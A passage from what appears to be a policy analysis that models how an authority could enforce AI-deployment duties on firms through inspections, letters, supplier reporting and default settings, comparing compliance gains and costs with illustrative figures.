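Appeals must also take little of the authority's time. Suppose a tenth of the notified firms, 445, dispute the notice. If a clerk can settle each dispute in two hours by looking at a screenshot, the appeals take about half a staff-year. If each one needs two days of legal work, they take about four and a half staff-years, the same as 67 inspections. A firm will pay an undeserved €300 fine if contesting it costs €600.

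False flags make up a larger share of notices as compliance rises. If 95 per cent of the 7,000 covered deployers complied, suppliers would report 315 offenders and 133 lawful firms, so about 30 per cent of the notices would be wrong. An authority that automates its notices in the first year should plan to bring back human review later.

### What happens after the notice

The 4,410 reported offenders haven't yet complied, so they aren't comparable with the 560 firms whose behaviour letters change. The closest evidence on the effect of a specific notice comes from Uganda, where firms corrected 23.8 per cent of the discrepancies that the tax authority listed for them. In Costa Rica, Brockmeyer and colleagues found that emails had more effect when they mentioned third parties' reports on the firm. At the Ugandan rate, about 1,050 of the 4,410 would comply and 3,360 would not.

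Inspections might then bring the remaining firms into compliance, but for a €5,000 duty the threat of inspection is strong enough only once the list of offenders is down to 3,000. For the threat to work immediately, the notices would have to persuade 1,410 firms, or 32 per cent. At the Ugandan rate, they would persuade 360 too few. If inspections then corrected 300 firms a year and none slipped back, the list would fall below 3,000 during the second year. The authority would have to keep inspecting until then, and a change of minister could easily end the programme first.

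### When the supplier does the work

If suppliers build the duty into their products as a default setting, it applies to the same 4,900 offenders. If 80 per cent of them leave it on, 3,920 comply without reading a letter, and total compliance rises from 30 to 69 per cent. On these assumptions, none of the other designs raises compliance nearly as much, but the gain depends on how many offenders leave the default on, and no one has measured that for AI agents.

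If suppliers reported every firm that switched off the supplier's AI notice, the authority's list would include the 980 offenders that do so. It would also include compliant firms that removed the notice because they already show their own. If half of the 2,100 compliant firms did this, the list would have 2,030 names, and sorting them would take about 2.5 inspector-years of quick checks.

### Changing the assumptions

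Much depends on how firms and suppliers react once the authority starts.

| What changes | Breaches found by 300 random inspections | Firms changed by letters | Offenders reported by suppliers | Offenders who comply by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 560 | 4,410 | 3,920 |
| Half of the covered offenders move to open-weight models | 147 | 560 | 2,205 | 1,960 to 2,450 |
| Suppliers report half of what they detect | 147 | 560 | 2,205 | 3,920 |
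| Neither outsiders nor suppliers can see the duty properly | 147 or fewer | 560 or fewer | 980, plus 210 false flags | Depends on the duty |

Reports fall by half when offenders move to open-weight models. The default holds up better, because the firms that bother to move are likely to be the ones that would have switched it off. If all 980 of those firms were among the 2,450 that left, every firm that stayed would comply. A firm that moves to avoid a log requirement may also keep the same chat window, including its label.

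Under-reporting by suppliers produces the same 2,205, but the authority can detect it by using 60 of its 300 inspections on a random sample. Those visits would find about 29 breaches, 21 of them at firms whose supplier takes part, and suppliers should have reported about 19 of those 21. If only about 9 had been reported, suppliers are under-reporting. The authority could not learn this from inspections based on the suppliers' own reports.

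The last row assumes that suppliers detect only 20 per cent of breaches and wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant firms. About one report in six would then be wrong. Neither the supplier nor anyone working from a desk can tell which reports are wrong, so the regulator would have to carry out an inspection before sending any notice. Inspections for all 1,190 reports would take up the inspectors' time for four years.

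A firm can also stay with its supplier, fix what the supplier reports and neglect everything else, as the companies in Ecuador did with their costs. Cato Institute's *Dodging the Taxman*, a brief based on a paper about those companies, suggests that reporting could still become more useful as it covers more transactions and as the tax authority gets better at checking the rest. That gives the AI authority a reason to move inspectors away from whatever suppliers report well.

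### Results for each type of duty

The 90 per cent detection rate suits some duties much better than others.

| Type of duty | Designs that hold up | Designs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside, such as an AI notice | Default label; quick checks of every agent with a known address | Breach reports from model providers, which can't see the chat window |
| Recorded inside the firm, such as a risk assessment | Letters to a list of names from suppliers, backed by inspections; defaults for logs only | Breach reports; defaults for anything that needs judgement |
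| Behaviour of the agent | Targeted inspections; limits built into suppliers' tools | Mass notices based on scans |
| Registration | Suppliers' lists matched against the register | Random inspections, which are far too slow |

Registration is the rule best suited to supplier reporting. The supplier only has to list its customers, and the authority finds the offenders itself by checking which customers are missing from the register. Most false flags would come from misspelt or outdated company names, which the flagged firm could clear up with one email.

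None of the designs does well on behaviour, the hardest type. Even the 147 from random inspections is doubtful here, because a day of testing can easily miss occasional misconduct. Built-in limits like those in Voroshilov's simulation prevent breaches instead of detecting them, and would work even at a firm that no inspector visits.

### What each design costs small firms

To compare the time that lawful firms lose under each design, we assume that a full inspection takes 20 hours of a firm's time, a letter takes one hour to read and act on, a wrong notice takes two hours to answer, and a supplier's questions about the agent take half an hour.

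| Design | Lawful firms affected | Hours they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | 90 | 1,800 |
| Targeted inspection | 30 | 600 |
| Letters | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Supplier reporting | 2,100, of which 42 also get a wrong notice | 1,134 |
| Default setting | Up to 2,100 | A few minutes each |

Total hours are similar for every design except the default, but the designs spread them very differently across firms. Random inspection takes half a working week from each of 90 firms, and letters take an hour from each of 1,200. A publicised case places no burden on lawful firms, but the firm in the news may lose its business.

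All of these costs are small next to the cost of complying. If notices persuade 1,050 firms to take on a €5,000 annual duty, those firms will spend €5.25 million a year, and some will drop the agent instead. Suppliers can help most by reducing this cost. If a model provider could keep adequate logs for €50 a month, which is a guess, the firm would pay €600 a year instead of €5,000.

### Using the designs together

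The designs work best in sequence, because each one leaves fewer cases for the next. For the AI notice, the default label brings 3,920 of the 7,000 offenders into compliance. The authority then checks the 2,030 agents whose owners removed the label, finds the 980 without a notice of their own and writes to them. If a tenth ignore the letter, the authority has to issue only 98 orders. This takes under four inspector-years, leaving about 240 full inspections for other duties.

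Participating suppliers still don't cover 2,100 offenders. If the authority can write to 40 per cent of them and a fifth of those respond, 168 comply. Overall compliance then reaches about 80 per cent, and nearly all the remaining offenders are firms that neither the authority nor any supplier can find. Publicity is the only design that doesn't need their addresses, so a publicised case is best used to reach them, though nobody knows how many would react.

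This design works much less well for risk assessments, because a default setting cannot write one and suppliers cannot judge whether one is good. Suppliers can still give the authority deployers' names, so its letters would reach 4,900 covered offenders. If a fifth responded, 980 would comply, compared with 560 when the authority uses only its own addresses. Adding the 168 uncovered firms and the 123 breaches that random inspections would still find brings compliance to 43 per cent. About half of the gain from the letters would fade in the second year unless the authority wrote again and the second letter worked as well as the first. The IRS experiment gives little reason to expect that it would.
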